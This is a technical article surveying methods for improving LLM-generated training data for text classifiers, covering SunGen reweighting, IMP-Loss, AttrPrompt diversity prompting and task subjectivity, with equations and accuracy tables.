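A filter has to decide in advance what a bad example looks like. SunGen, the method presented in *Self-Guided Noise-Free Data Generation for Efficient Zero-Shot Learning*, instead learns how much influence each text should have, and it uses no human labels to do so. The procedure has two nested loops:

1. Give every synthetic text a weight of 0.5.
2. In the inner loop, train the classifier with each text's cross-entropy loss multiplied by its weight.
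3. In the outer loop, measure the classifier's loss on 50,000 synthetic texts, using a different loss that tolerates wrong labels.
4. Raise the weights of texts that helped to lower this outer loss, and reduce the others.
5. Repeat 50 times.

Step 4 needs to know how the outer loss would change if one weight changed. Gao and colleagues simplify the problem by considering only the last training step. That step moves the classifier's parameters θ against the weighted gradients of the *N* training texts, so for a step of size *s*:

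$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{outer}}}{\partial w_i}\approx-\frac{s}{N}\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{outer}}\cdot\nabla_\theta \ell_i$$

Here ℓᵢ is the cross-entropy loss of text *i*. If training on the text also lowers the outer loss, the product of the two gradients is positive, and the text should get more weight. A rave review labelled negative pushes the classifier the opposite way from most rave reviews, so its weight tends to fall.

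The outer texts come from the same generator and contain the same kinds of wrong labels. With ordinary cross-entropy in the outer loop, the method had little effect. The LSTM's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 74.1% on IMDb and fell slightly on Amazon and Yelp reviews. With a noise-tolerant loss, accuracy reached 84.1% on IMDb and rose by about four points on both Amazon and Yelp.

### Why some losses tolerate wrong labels

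Such a loss has a special property. If the loss for a text is added up over all *K* possible labels, the total is always the same constant *C*, whatever the classifier predicts:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ell\big(f(x),j\big)=C$$

Suppose a label is wrong with probability η, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other *K* − 1 classes. For a text whose true class is *y*, the expected loss is:

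$$(1-\eta)\,\ell(f(x),y)+\frac{\eta}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq y}\ell(f(x),j)$$

Because the losses over all labels add up to *C*, those for the wrong labels add up to *C* minus the loss for the right one. Substituting this gives:

$$\left(1-\frac{\eta K}{K-1}\right)\ell(f(x),y)+\frac{\eta C}{K-1}$$

The first term is the loss with the correct label, multiplied by a number that is positive as long as η is below (*K* − 1)/*K*. The second term does not depend on the classifier. A classifier that minimises the loss with correct labels therefore also minimises the loss with noisy labels.

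SunGen's main choice is reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of label and prediction:

$$\ell=-\sum_k p_k\log q_k$$

Reverse cross-entropy takes the logarithm of the label. A hard label contains zeros, whose logarithm is infinite, so a fixed negative number replaces log 0. If that number is −4, the loss is 4(1 − *p*ᵧ), where *p*ᵧ is the predicted probability of the labelled class. With two classes, the losses for the two labels add up to 4 whatever the classifier predicts. If 20% of a set of clearly positive reviews are wrongly labelled negative, the expected loss is 3.2 − 2.4*p*, where *p* is the predicted probability of positive. This loss is lowest at *p* = 1, whereas cross-entropy would be lowest at *p* = 0.8.

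Both classifiers would call the reviews positive. In practice, the losses differ in how much weight they give to a text the classifier gets wrong. The gradient of cross-entropy contains a factor of 1/*p*, where *p* is the predicted probability of the label, so a label predicted at 1% gets 90 times the weight of one predicted at 90%. Many of the labels at 1% are mistakes, and the classifier ends up memorising them. The gradient of reverse cross-entropy has no such factor.

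The same property makes reverse cross-entropy a poor loss for training a network, and in a test by Gao and colleagues it hardly fell during training. On a million synthetic IMDb reviews, the LSTM reached 81.9% with reverse cross-entropy alone and 86.6% with SunGen, which uses that loss only to set the weights. On Amazon and Yelp reviews, reverse cross-entropy alone was slightly worse than ordinary training.

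The proof extends to mistakes that depend on the text, under two further conditions. A classifier must be able to reach zero loss on correct labels, and the error rate must stay below (*K* − 1)/*K* for every text. In a two-class task, a generator that mislabels 90% of sarcastic reviews breaks the second condition. The multiplier for those reviews is then 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so minimising the loss pushes the classifier towards the wrong label.

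### What SunGen gained

The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the eight tasks that Gao and colleagues tested, and the average over all eight. GPT-2 XL generated the texts. In the DBpedia task, the classifier sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 types, such as company or village.

| Task | LSTM, ZeroGen | LSTM, SunGen | DistilBERT, ZeroGen | DistilBERT, SunGen | DistilBERT, human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
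| IMDb | 71.52 | 84.10 | 84.28 | 89.38 | 87.24 |
| Yelp | 84.95 | 89.06 | 87.58 | 89.19 | 95.42 |
| SUBJ | 69.15 | 75.85 | 80.45 | 83.25 | 95.95 |
| AG News | 73.34 | 79.75 | 76.48 | 80.49 | 94.51 |
| DBpedia | 67.02 | 72.07 | 79.32 | 82.67 | 99.14 |
| Average of eight | 74.35 | 81.61 | 83.20 | 86.00 | 92.28 |

SunGen improved both classifiers on every task. The LSTM, which has no pre-training to protect it from wrong labels, gained more than DistilBERT. On IMDb, DistilBERT trained with SunGen scored higher than DistilBERT trained on human labels. On news topics and encyclopedia entries, the SunGen version remained 14 and 16 points behind, so reweighting left most of the problems with those synthetic sets uncorrected.

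The comparison somewhat overstates SunGen's advantage, because both methods trained on 200,000 texts but SunGen chose its texts from a million. When the LSTM trains on the whole million, it reaches 78.3% on IMDb, an improvement more than half as large as SunGen's. Training on SunGen's selection still beat training on the whole million by 1.8 points on Amazon reviews and 2.8 points on Yelp reviews.

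Selection still greatly reduces the amount of training needed. On IMDb, a classifier trained on 20,000 texts chosen by SunGen reached 80.0% accuracy, higher than one trained on the full million. On Amazon and Yelp, 50,000 selected texts were not enough to beat the full million, but 100,000 were.

### Better training from less correct labels

The weight formula may explain why SunGen's selections from Amazon and Yelp trained better classifiers although fewer of their labels matched the reference classifier's. Once the classifier gives a text's label a probability of 99%, the text's gradient is close to zero, so its weight has little effect. Training on a correctly labelled text at 60% can still improve the classifier a lot, so that text gains weight. The reference classifier also tends to get such texts wrong.

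On IMDb, where roughly a quarter of the labels looked wrong, SunGen mainly removed mislabelled reviews. Only 4.6% of the 10,000 reviews with the lowest weights had labels that matched the reference classifier's. On Amazon, where few labels were wrong, 61.5% of the lowest-weighted reviews had matching labels, so SunGen was discarding many correctly labelled but presumably redundant texts.

Results from a cruder filter support this explanation. Gao and colleagues also kept the 200,000 texts whose labels the classifier predicted most confidently during training. This raised accuracy on IMDb from 71.5% to 80.0%, but lowered it from 80.5% to 70.4% on Amazon and from 85.0% to 76.9% on Yelp. Where most labels are right, a confidence filter removes the difficult texts. However, nobody read the reviews SunGen selected to check their labels, so some of the mismatches may be real mistakes. *Less is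 More* (2025), on choosing subsets of synthetic data, warns that methods favouring hard examples can also select mislabelled ones.

Dropping difficult texts can also help. *Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching* (2025) removed texts of the wrong class and those with the highest loss from a synthetic set. This reduced the set from 200 examples to 68 and improved the model trained on it by 1.9%.

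### Texts the generator never wrote

SunGen's theory assumes that synthetic data cover everything in real data. Formally, there must be a weight *w*\* for every text *x* and label *y* such that:

$$P_{\text{real}}(x,y)=w^*(x,y)\,P_{\text{synthetic}}(x,y)$$

Gao and colleagues consider this reasonable because language models write such a wide range of text. But if a generator never writes sarcastic reviews, the right-hand side is zero for every sarcastic review, and no weighting can correct for their absence. Texts that the generator writes too rarely are also a problem. If 10% of real reviews are sarcastic but only 0.1% of synthetic ones are, matching the real proportion would require giving each non-sarcastic review a weight of about 0.009, which would reduce a million texts to the equivalent of 10,000.

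Nothing in SunGen would lead to that adjustment either, because its outer loop tests the classifier on synthetic texts, which don't show how common sarcasm is among real users. The proof shows that the outer loss is robust to wrong labels on a given set of texts, but not that those texts are the right ones to test on.

In cross-subject tests by Choi and colleagues, SunGen improved DistilBERT trained on synthetic film reviews by only 0.8 points on restaurant reviews and 1.1 on tweets. Training instead on uncorrected synthetic text of the same kind as the test data added five and six points respectively. By this rough comparison, reweighting closed less than a fifth of the gap caused by training on the wrong kind of text. SunGen also helped less with film reviews in these tests, adding 1.5 points for DistilBERT on IMDb, compared with 5.1 in the original experiments.

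Rewriting the texts is a more direct remedy. Lin and colleagues noticed that language models often add a reason to a request, such as an upcoming trip when asking to freeze a bank account, and that real users seldom do. They trained a smaller model, the Refiner, to turn batches of seven generated requests into one that resembled a real request. They trained it on real requests from other subjects, such as banking when the target was travel. Training DistilBERT on the Refiner's output raised its accuracy from 73.8% to 76.9% on intents for which the Refiner had seen no real examples. Without training on real requests, the same rewriting model left accuracy at 73.8%, so the gain came from the real data, even though they covered other intents. A classifier trained on human requests for the target intents scored 95.4%.

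SunGen seemed to gain little from real data. Gao and colleagues replaced the synthetic texts in the outer loop with 1,000 human-labelled ones and used ordinary cross-entropy. The LSTM did slightly better on Amazon, slightly worse on Yelp and two to three points worse on two sets of film reviews. They did not train the classifier on the 1,000 texts, though that would be the obvious use for them. The rest of the process also used human labels, to choose prompts. For five of the eight tasks, they wrote five prompts and kept the one with which GPT-2 XL classified real texts best.

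### Weights from a few hundred real texts

Kuo, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM-Generated Data Are Equal*, start from a small real dataset and use it to judge the synthetic one. Their weights come from importance sampling, a standard way of estimating an average over one distribution with samples from another. If *P* is the real distribution and *Q* the synthetic one, each synthetic example gets the weight:

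$$w=\frac{P(y\mid x)}{Q(y\mid x)}$$

Averaging over synthetic examples then cancels *Q*(*y* | *x*), because each label turns up with exactly that probability:

$$\sum_x Q(x)\sum_y Q(y\mid x)\,\frac{P(y\mid x)}{Q(y\mid x)}\,\big(-\log p_y\big)=\sum_x Q(x)\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,\big(-\log p_y\big)$$

The right-hand side is the loss the classifier would have if the synthetic texts had labels from the real distribution. The texts still come from *Q*. Kuo and colleagues assume that a good prompt makes them resemble real ones, so this method also corrects labels but does not fill gaps in coverage.

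The true probabilities are unknown, so IMP-Loss estimates them with two BERT models, one trained on the small real set and the other on the synthetic set. Each synthetic example's weight is the probability that the real-data model gives its label, divided by the probability that the synthetic-data model gives it. If a synthetic tweet is labelled "ironic" and the two models give that label probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9 respectively, the tweet's weight is 0.33. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, the weight is 1.6. The weight is higher when the label agrees with the real data and when the example is unusual in the synthetic set.

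DIMP-Loss, the dynamic version, avoids training a second model by using the current classifier's probability as the denominator. A text therefore loses weight as the classifier learns it. If the real-data model gives the text's label a probability of 0.8, the weight is 1.6 when the classifier gives it 0.5 and about 0.8 when the classifier gives it 0.99. A wrongly labelled text can still get a high weight. If the real-data model gives the wrong label 0.1 and the classifier gives it only 0.02, the weight is 5. In a test with deliberately swapped labels, however, the swapped examples had lower weights on average than the originals.

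The tests of both versions used GPT-3.5 as the generator, eight real examples in each prompt, and BERT as the classifier. Financial Phrasebank contains sentences from business news, labelled positive, negative or neutral from an investor's point of view. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training data and method | Financial Phrasebank | Ironic tweets | MRPC (same meaning or not) |
|---|---|---|---|
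| Small real set (242, 200 and 408 texts) | 78.05 | 62.50 | 73.16 |
| Small real set, DIMP-Loss | 79.87 | 69.01 | 74.84 |
| Synthetic (10,012, 3,000 and 3,005 texts) | 77.39 | 76.91 | 72.00 |
| Synthetic, SunGen | 80.45 | 78.96 | 71.65 |
| Synthetic, IMP-Loss | 82.09 | 81.89 | 75.83 |
| Synthetic, DIMP-Loss | 82.67 | 78.44 | 75.83 |
| Large real set (3,392, 2,862 and 3,668 texts) | 84.74 | 68.75 | 80.92 |

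With ordinary training, classifiers trained on 10,012 synthetic financial news sentences did worse than those trained on 242 real ones, and classifiers trained on 3,005 synthetic MRPC pairs did worse than those trained on 408 real ones. These differences could be due to chance, since they are only about a point and each figure is the best of four runs. Even so, the synthetic sets lacked the clear advantage that their much larger size should have given them.

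Weighting turned those small deficits into leads of 4.6 and 2.7 points over the small real set. Much of the improvement came from the real-data model. On Financial Phrasebank, weighting by that model's probability alone gave 81.35%, which was most of the gain. Both new methods also beat GPT-3.5 with eight examples in its prompt, which scored 79.46%, 63.39% and 69.28%.

The synthetic texts contributed less than those leads suggest. DIMP-Loss also improved training on the small real set, and training on 3,005 synthetic pairs scored only one point higher than that on MRPC. Kuo and colleagues leave out the simplest alternative, which is to train on the few hundred real texts and the synthetic ones together. Piedboeuf and Langlais found that moving a similar number of validation texts into the training set helped far more than adding ChatGPT's texts.

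The irony results are odd. A classifier trained on 3,000 synthetic tweets scored eight points higher than one trained on 2,862 human-labelled tweets, although GPT-3.5 itself was poor at recognising irony. In Piedboeuf and Langlais's experiments, training on ChatGPT's texts had lowered accuracy on ironic tweets. I would not base a general claim on either result.

DIMP-Loss adds little training time. Training on the financial texts took 333 seconds with ordinary cross-entropy, 372 with DIMP-Loss, 733 with IMP-Loss and 2,680 with SunGen. DIMP-Loss is the most practical of these reweighting methods for anyone with a few hundred labelled texts.

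### Keeping texts close to real ones

Comparing synthetic texts with real examples can also identify those that don't fit their class. In *Geometric Filtering of LLM-Generated Samples for Few-Shot Text Classification*, Schindler and Ruz (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash write three times as many texts as they needed. They converted all texts to embeddings and kept the synthetic ones closest to real examples of their class. They then trained simple classifiers on the same embeddings.

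They compared this with SMOTE, an older method that creates extra training points by interpolating between the embeddings of real texts. With 10 real texts per class, the filtered and weighted synthetic texts raised the average F1 score from 67.2 to 72.1. The lead over SMOTE shrank to 2.2 points with 25 real texts per class and 0.8 with 50. Results were similar with four other generators, including GPT-5-mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku.

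Most of that lead probably comes from the generated texts rather than the filter. Schindler and Ruz beat SMOTE by 2.2 points on average when they trained on all the candidates in order of closeness, and by 2.7 when they stopped at the closest half. In a related task, finding names in text, adding unfiltered texts improved on real data alone by 8.4 points. Filtering added another 0.9, which could be chance.

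Combining several criteria did worse than filtering by distance alone. On the name-finding task, the strictest combination rejected every candidate in six of nine settings. The distance filter scored a point below SMOTE on Banking77, whose 77 classes are all kinds of question about the same bank. A text there can be close to real examples of several classes at once, so distance doesn't show which label is right.

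## Whether generated texts are too uniform

Relabelling, filtering and reweighting can't add kinds of text that the generator never produced, so some researchers see uniform text, rather than wrong labels, as the main defect of generated data.

### What typical reviews fail to teach

Suppose a generator writes 10,000 film reviews and labels every one correctly. The positive reviews contain only praise and the negative ones only complaints. A simple classifier learns a weight for each word, adds up the weights in a review, and turns the total *s* into a probability that the review is positive:

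$$p(\text{positive})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Say it learns +2 for "superb" and for "beautiful", and −2 for "bored". A real user then writes:

> Superb cast, beautiful photography, and I was bored after twenty minutes.

The total is 2, so the classifier labels the review positive with 88% confidence, although most people would read it as a complaint. No training review contained both praise and complaint, so the classifier could not learn that one complaint can outweigh two compliments. More reviews of the same kind would not help. When every review is clear-cut, larger weights always fit the labels better, so training keeps increasing them. If the weights double, the total is 4 and the classifier labels the review positive with 98% confidence.

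Unusual reviews cause a similar problem. "I have seen better acting in a hostage video" contains none of the usual complaints, and "better acting" looks like praise. BERT should perform better than this simple classifier because its pre-training data included mixed and sarcastic sentences, but fine-tuning on typical reviews trains it only to tell clear cases apart.

Some of the uniformity comes from language models themselves. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, gave three families of open models the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of passages from their training data. They compared the models' continuations with the real ones, using an estimate of the effective number of different continuations. OLMo's training data scored 339. The model scored 219 when it always chose the most likely token, and 297 when it sampled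 tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Even with proportional sampling, the three families scored 8–12% below their training data. The continuations were only two to four tokens long, so the gap for whole reviews could be larger or smaller.

### Telling the generator what to vary

A developer can ask for variety directly. Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, presented AttrPrompt, which adds randomly chosen attributes such as length, style and subtopic to each prompt. It has four steps:

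1. Ask ChatGPT which attributes matter for the type of text, and have a person choose among its suggestions.
2. Ask ChatGPT for possible values of each attribute, and again keep the good ones.
3. For attributes that depend on the class, such as subtopic, drop any value that also fits a similar class. The effect of tariffs on manufacturers, for example, fits both "economy" and "international business".
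4. For every new text, draw one value of each attribute at random and put them all in the prompt.

For *New York Times* news, AttrPrompt combined ten subtopics per class with six locations, five writing styles and two lengths, giving 600 combinations. One prompt for the class "federal budget" might request a short piece of investigative journalism about defence spending in North America. A plain prompt requests only a news story about the federal budget. The three plain-prompt stories that Yu and colleagues print all begin in Washington, while their three AttrPrompt stories are about Germany, Mexico and Japan.

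They used GPT-3.5 to generate as many texts as each real training set contained, between 9,000 and 27,000, and trained BERT on the generated texts. The table gives accuracy in per cent on real texts. "Filter" refers to step 3.

| Dataset | Classes | Plain prompt | Attributes, no filter | Attributes and filter | Real training texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* news | 26 | 75.5 | 80.4 | 81.3 | 83.8 |
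| Amazon reviews, by product type | 23 | 57.3 | 61.7 | 66.1 | 82.2 |
| Reddit posts, by community | 45 | 53.5 | 61.2 | 63.3 | 84.2 |
| StackExchange posts, by topic | 50 | 42.9 | 45.9 | 49.0 | 67.6 |

AttrPrompt gained 6 to 10 points over plain prompts, but it remained far behind real data on three of the four datasets. The true gap may be wider, because the test sets and the generated sets had equal numbers of texts per class, whereas the largest class in the real training sets was at least 150 times the size of the smallest.

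AttrPrompt also matched or beat the full set of plain-prompt texts on all four datasets at 5% of the query cost. This suggests that the plain-prompt texts were repetitive, because a few hundred AttrPrompt news stories trained BERT as well as 9,000 plain ones. The saving is trivial, since the 9,000 plain stories cost about $7.

Raising the sampling temperature did not help as much as varying the attributes in the prompt. On the news dataset, plain prompts gave an accuracy of 76.0% at a temperature of 1, 76.8% at 1.5 and 76.6% at 2. Texts generated at a higher temperature can still have similar content, such as stories about the federal budget that all begin in Washington. Yu and colleagues also tried fixing one attribute while the others varied, which usually lowered accuracy. A fixed prompt that combined the best single value of every attribute did much worse than random combinations. The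 gain therefore seems to come from variety rather than from a particularly good style or length.

### The regional bias

Yu and colleagues measured where the news stories took place by training a separate classifier on AttrPrompt's texts, whose intended locations they knew. The classifier placed 68% of the plain-prompt stories in North America and 0.7% in Africa. These shares are approximate, because the classifier agreed with human readers on only 82% of a sample of plain-prompt stories, many of which had no clear location.

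Real *New York Times* stories are also heavily biased towards North America, so the generator's bias partly reflects the newspaper's. But the two biases can differ within a class. For example, the generated tennis stories were set more often in Oceania than in North America, and the reverse was true of the real ones.

AttrPrompt spread its stories fairly evenly over the continents, so its overall mix of locations matched the newspaper's less closely than the mix from plain prompts did. Classifiers trained on its stories still performed better. For sorting news by topic, covering many kinds of story may matter more than having them in realistic proportions.

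### More variety or cleaner labels?

Yu and colleagues conclude that a lack of variety limits generated data more than wrong labels do. Their main evidence comes from combining AttrPrompt's more varied prompts with methods designed to cope with wrong labels. SunGen, which reweights the texts, scored 75.8% on news and 54.3% on Amazon reviews with plain-prompt texts, compared with 75.5% and 57.3% for ordinary training. With AttrPrompt's texts, SunGen scored 81.7% and 63.9%. SuperGen's training methods also hardly helped with plain-prompt texts and scored much higher with AttrPrompt's.

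However, AttrPrompt probably improved the labels too. Step 3 removes subtopics that could produce texts of the wrong class, and it accounts for half of the gain on Amazon reviews. The prompts for Amazon and Reddit also included an instruction to avoid similar classes. Without step 3, the attributes added 3 to 8 points, which is a fairer estimate of how much variety helped.

The balance may also differ between tasks. In a smaller test with DistilBERT and 6,000 generated texts, AttrPrompt raised accuracy from 74.3% to 82.7% on AG News and from 79.4% to 83.6% on SST-2, but only from 85.6% to 85.9% on IMDb. SunGen had reached about 89% on both film review datasets, SST-2 and IMDb, with texts from the much weaker GPT-2 XL, although it selected them from a far larger pool. News topics cover many subjects that a plain prompt can miss, whereas most film reviews express praise and complaint in similar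 ways.

### Forbidden words and unusual examples

Variety of wording is easier to produce than variety of subject, but it does less for accuracy. Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance*, tested three devices that researchers had used to get more varied paraphrases from paid workers:

- **Taboo words:** the prompt forbids the three words most characteristic of the class's earlier paraphrases.
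- **Hints:** the prompt includes three of the most unusual earlier paraphrases of the same seed example.
- **Chaining:** the generator paraphrases its own most unusual paraphrases.

Cegin and colleagues used five generators, including GPT-4 and Llama-2 70B, on six datasets, starting from six seed examples per class. Taboo words enlarged the vocabulary in all 30 combinations of generator and dataset, by roughly 2–10%. The researchers report that the increases were not statistically significant, but such a consistent result is hard to attribute to chance.

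The larger vocabulary did not reliably improve the classifiers. With BERT-large, taboo words significantly raised accuracy in one combination and significantly lowered it in three. With Mistral 7B as the classifier, they raised it in nine and lowered it in two. Hints had no consistent effect on vocabulary, but they raised Mistral's average accuracy in 25 of the 30 combinations, significantly in 14, with relative gains of 1–11%. BERT's gains were 0.6–2.5% and rarely significant. Chaining made little difference, and a prompt with both hints and taboo words did worse than a prompt with only one of them.

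Hints resemble the seed examples in few-shot generation, and those examples can be chosen in different ways. Cegin, Pecher and colleagues compared eight selection methods against random selection and against using no examples in *Use Random Selection for Now* (2024). Some methods chose the texts most or least similar to a given seed. Others first trained a classifier and chose texts that were easy or hard for it to classify, or that it classified correctly at one point in training and incorrectly later. One had the generator write examples and then showed it the most dissimilar of these.

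For each of seven datasets, three language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters started from 20 real texts per class and either paraphrased these seed texts or wrote new ones. RoBERTa was then trained on the real and generated texts together. The seed texts were drawn at random three times, which gave 63 comparisons (3 models × 7 datasets × 3 draws). The table counts how often each method produced the best classifier.

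| Examples in the prompt | Best on texts from the same source | Best on texts from another source |
|---|---|---|
| random | 20 | 6 |
| most similar to a seed | 16 | 7 |
| dissimilar generated examples | 6 | 14 |
| none | 0 | 10 |
| the six other methods, in total | 21 | 26 |

Choosing examples at random worked best most often when the test texts came from the same dataset as the seeds. The researchers also tested classifiers on texts from other datasets. For instance, a classifier trained on tweets was tested on Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops. In these tests, using dissimilar generated examples worked best most often, and leaving out examples came second. Cegin and colleagues suggest that real examples make the generated texts more like the seeds, which helps only if users write like the seeds.

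None of the methods gave a consistent improvement, and the average differences were small or negative. Random choice takes no extra work, so it is a sensible default for someone who has a random sample of real texts. The experiment did not test the case where a developer has only a few examples, all from one unusual customer.

### Why a measure of diversity can mislead

Different measures of variety can give conflicting results, as they do for *New York Times* news. Similarity here is the average closeness in meaning between two texts, measured by an embedding model, so lower similarity means more variety.

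| Training texts | Similarity, whole set | Similarity, within a class | Different words | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain prompts | 0.135 | 0.568 | 20,600 | 75.5% |
| AttrPrompt | 0.182 | 0.474 | 21,400 | 81.3% |
| real | 0.122 | 0.358 | 70,800 | 83.8% |

AttrPrompt's texts look less varied than those from plain prompts over the whole set, but they were more varied within a class. With 26 classes of equal size, about 96% of all possible pairs contain texts from different classes, and AttrPrompt made those pairs more alike by using the same locations and styles in every class. The within-class figure is more relevant to a classifier, which has to recognise each class in all its forms. Vocabulary size is also a poor guide, since AttrPrompt increased it by only 4% but raised accuracy by nearly six points.

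Self-BLEU, another common measure of variety, measures how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in the other texts, so a lower score is meant to indicate more variety. The synthetic film reviews in *Self-Guided Noise-Free Data Generation for Efficient Zero-Shot Learning* score as more varied than the real ones, though few people who read both would agree. The real IMDb reviews probably score worse because they are much longer, and long texts share more stock phrases such as "one of the best films". Mistakes can also lower the score, because a review that drifts into an unrelated subject shares few phrases with the others, and even words drawn at random from a dictionary would score as more varied than any film review.

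Generated texts can be varied and still be worse training data than real ones. In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had a language model write five-sentence stories and controlled their variety by changing the number of topics it could draw on. They then trained models of 124 million to 8 billion parameters on the stories. Using more topics lowered the models' loss on real stories. But models trained on generated stories did worse than models trained on real ones, even when the generated stories repeated fewer five-word sequences.

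Zhu and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, a difference between the texts a model is trained on and those it is used on. Their estimate of the distance between generated and real stories rose from 2.45 for the least varied set to 3.02 for the most varied, and the generated stories also differed in length. Variety helped even though the more varied stories were less like real ones, so variety and similarity to real texts need to be measured separately. This is indirect evidence about classifiers, because the models completed stories instead of classifying texts.

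### How a classifier learns each text

Another approach ignores wording and watches how a classifier learns each text. Lago and colleagues trained RoBERTa on human and synthetic datasets and recorded the probability *p*ₜ that it gave to each text's label at *T* points during training. From these they calculated the average and the standard deviation:

$$\text{confidence}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t,\qquad \text{variability}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(p_t-\text{confidence}\big)^2}$$

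A third measure, correctness, is the share of those points at which the classifier's top answer matched the label. If the classifier gives a review's label probabilities of 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and only its first answer is wrong, the review has a confidence of 0.65, a variability of 0.23 and a correctness of 0.75. Easy texts have high confidence and low variability, hard texts have low values of both, and ambiguous texts have high variability.

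Synthetic texts were mostly easier to learn than human ones on two tasks, grading SST-5's film reviews and identifying emotions in tweets. Gemma-3 27B reproduced the human mix of easy, hard and ambiguous film reviews fairly well, but it failed to produce hard tweets. This fits *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, which reported low diversity on subjective tasks. Generators also differed. On film reviews, Llama's texts were about as hard to learn as Qwen's, while Olmo's resembled Gemma's.

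Prompts had less influence than the choice of generator. Lago and colleagues showed the generator easy, ambiguous and hard human examples, and also tried asking directly for ambiguous texts. For film reviews, the direct request slightly raised variability with five of the six generators, but the resulting classifiers averaged 39.6% accuracy with both this prompt and the plainest one. On the other tasks, the effects went in both directions.

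They then trained RoBERTa-large on only a third of each dataset, chosen by difficulty. The table gives accuracy in per cent on SST-5. An asterisk marks classifiers that scored exactly 20.0% on Yelp reviews with five grades, which is the score a classifier gets by giving every review the same grade.

| Texts used | Human | Gemma-3 12B | Qwen-3 8B | Llama-3.1 8B | Olmo-3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
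| all | 58.1 | 38.3 | 40.4 | 40.7 | 43.0 |
| random third | 54.2 | 38.7 | 37.0 | 37.0 | 17.6* |
| highest confidence | 56.5 | 19.9 | 28.9 | 17.6* | 38.6 |
| highest correctness | 59.3 | 42.4 | 35.5 | 39.0 | 38.3 |
| highest variability | 51.6 | 38.9 | 36.8 | 17.6* | 38.2 |
| lowest confidence | 33.2 | 37.6 | 18.1* | 37.9 | 12.6* |
| lowest correctness | 30.2 | 42.0 | 33.3 | 23.1* | 37.9 |

The easiest third of the human reviews was almost as useful for training as the full set, but with three of the four generators, the easiest third trained a very poor classifier. This may be because easy human reviews still differ from one another, while easy synthetic ones mean nearly the same thing. But the asterisks suggest that training sometimes failed altogether, even on a random third, and a failed run is weak evidence about the texts.

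Selecting by correctness worked best overall. On the emotion task, choosing a third of Qwen's tweets this way raised the score, which measures overlap between the predicted and true emotions, from 40.8 to 49.0. The score rose by about two points with Gemma's and Llama's tweets and fell by nearly four with Olmo's. Like the confidence filter in the SunGen experiments, this selection probably removed both wrong labels and difficult texts with correct labels, so we can't tell from the gain which of the two did more harm.

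### An experiment that would separate the two

In Ding and colleagues' film-review test, BERT lost far more accuracy when trained on sentences GPT-3 had written than on real sentences GPT-3 had labelled. This comes close to answering whether generated texts are too uniform, but some of the generated sentences may have had the wrong labels, which the researchers did not correct.

A cleaner experiment would start with two sets of synthetic reviews from the same generator, one from a plain prompt and one from varied prompts, with equal lengths and equal numbers per class. People would label every review and remove any that fit no class. The researchers would then train the same classifier four times:

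| | Human labels | Human labels with a fixed share made wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform texts | A | B |
| Varied texts | C | D |

The wrong labels in B and D would follow the generator's pattern of mistakes, at the same rate in both sets. Classifiers trained on each set would be scored on real test reviews. C's score minus A's would measure the harm from uniform text when all labels are right, and A's minus B's would measure the harm from wrong labels when the text is uniform. If the drop from A to B were larger than the drop from C to D, that would suggest uniform text makes wrong labels more damaging. A classifier trained on real reviews with human labels would show how much of the gap between generated and real data remains once the text is varied and the labels are right.

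The test set should include enough mixed, sarcastic and oddly worded reviews to score them separately. If uniformity is the generated texts' main defect, classifier A should do well on typical reviews and badly on these, despite its perfect labels. Labelling two sets of 3,000 reviews would cost $420 to $600 at Ding and colleagues' prices for human labels.

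## Which tasks benefit, and how much real data changes the answer

Generated data is far more useful for some tasks than for others. BERT sorted real news by topic fairly well after training on news articles written by GPT-3.5. But when it was trained on humorous and serious texts by GPT-3.5, it distinguished real humorous texts from serious ones not much better than chance. BERT trained on real examples did this with 97% accuracy.

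### Ten tasks ranked by subjectivity

Both results come from *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, in which Li, Zhu and colleagues argued in 2023 that generated data works less well for more subjective tasks. To rank ten tasks by objectivity, they showed 54 crowd workers ten random pairs of tasks each and asked which task in each pair was more objective, meaning that clear features of the text determine its class without personal interpretation. This gave 540 judgements, about 12 for each of the 45 possible pairs. They ranked the tasks by the majority choice for each pair, and tasks shared a rank when those choices were circular (A over B, B over C, and C over A).

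GPT-3.5 then wrote 3,000 texts per class with zero-shot prompts and another 3,000 per class with few-shot prompts. The zero-shot prompts gave it a role, such as film critic, then a class and usually a length, and regularly asked for more variety. The few-shot prompts added a few real examples, drawn at random each time, and told it to imitate them without rewording them. Li and colleagues trained BERT on equal numbers of real and synthetic texts by shrinking the larger set, and averaged three runs. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, and lists the tasks roughly from least to most subjective.

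| Task | Classes | Real | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 3 | 95.3 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Relation between two named things | 4 | 98.6 | 92.4 | 96.4 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 2 | 87.6 | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Text-message spam | 2 | 97.2 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Emotion in Reddit comments | 3 | 93.7 | 72.7 | 81.9 |
| Ironic tweets | 2 | 72.2 | 63.4 | 81.5 |
| Emotion in tweets | 4 | 77.7 | 58.1 | 64.6 |
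| Sarcastic headlines | 2 | 89.9 | 51.1 | 63.6 |
| Financial news sentiment | 3 | 83.2 | 48.2 | 70.6 |
| Humorous short texts | 2 | 97.0 | 56.0 | 86.9 |

On the four most objective tasks, classifiers trained on zero-shot data scored an average of 5.5 points below those trained on real data. On the other six, the average gap was 27.4 points. Adding real examples to the prompt reduced these gaps to 3.9 and 10.8 points. Identifying ironic tweets was the only task on which classifiers trained on few-shot data outperformed those trained on real data, by 9.3 points.

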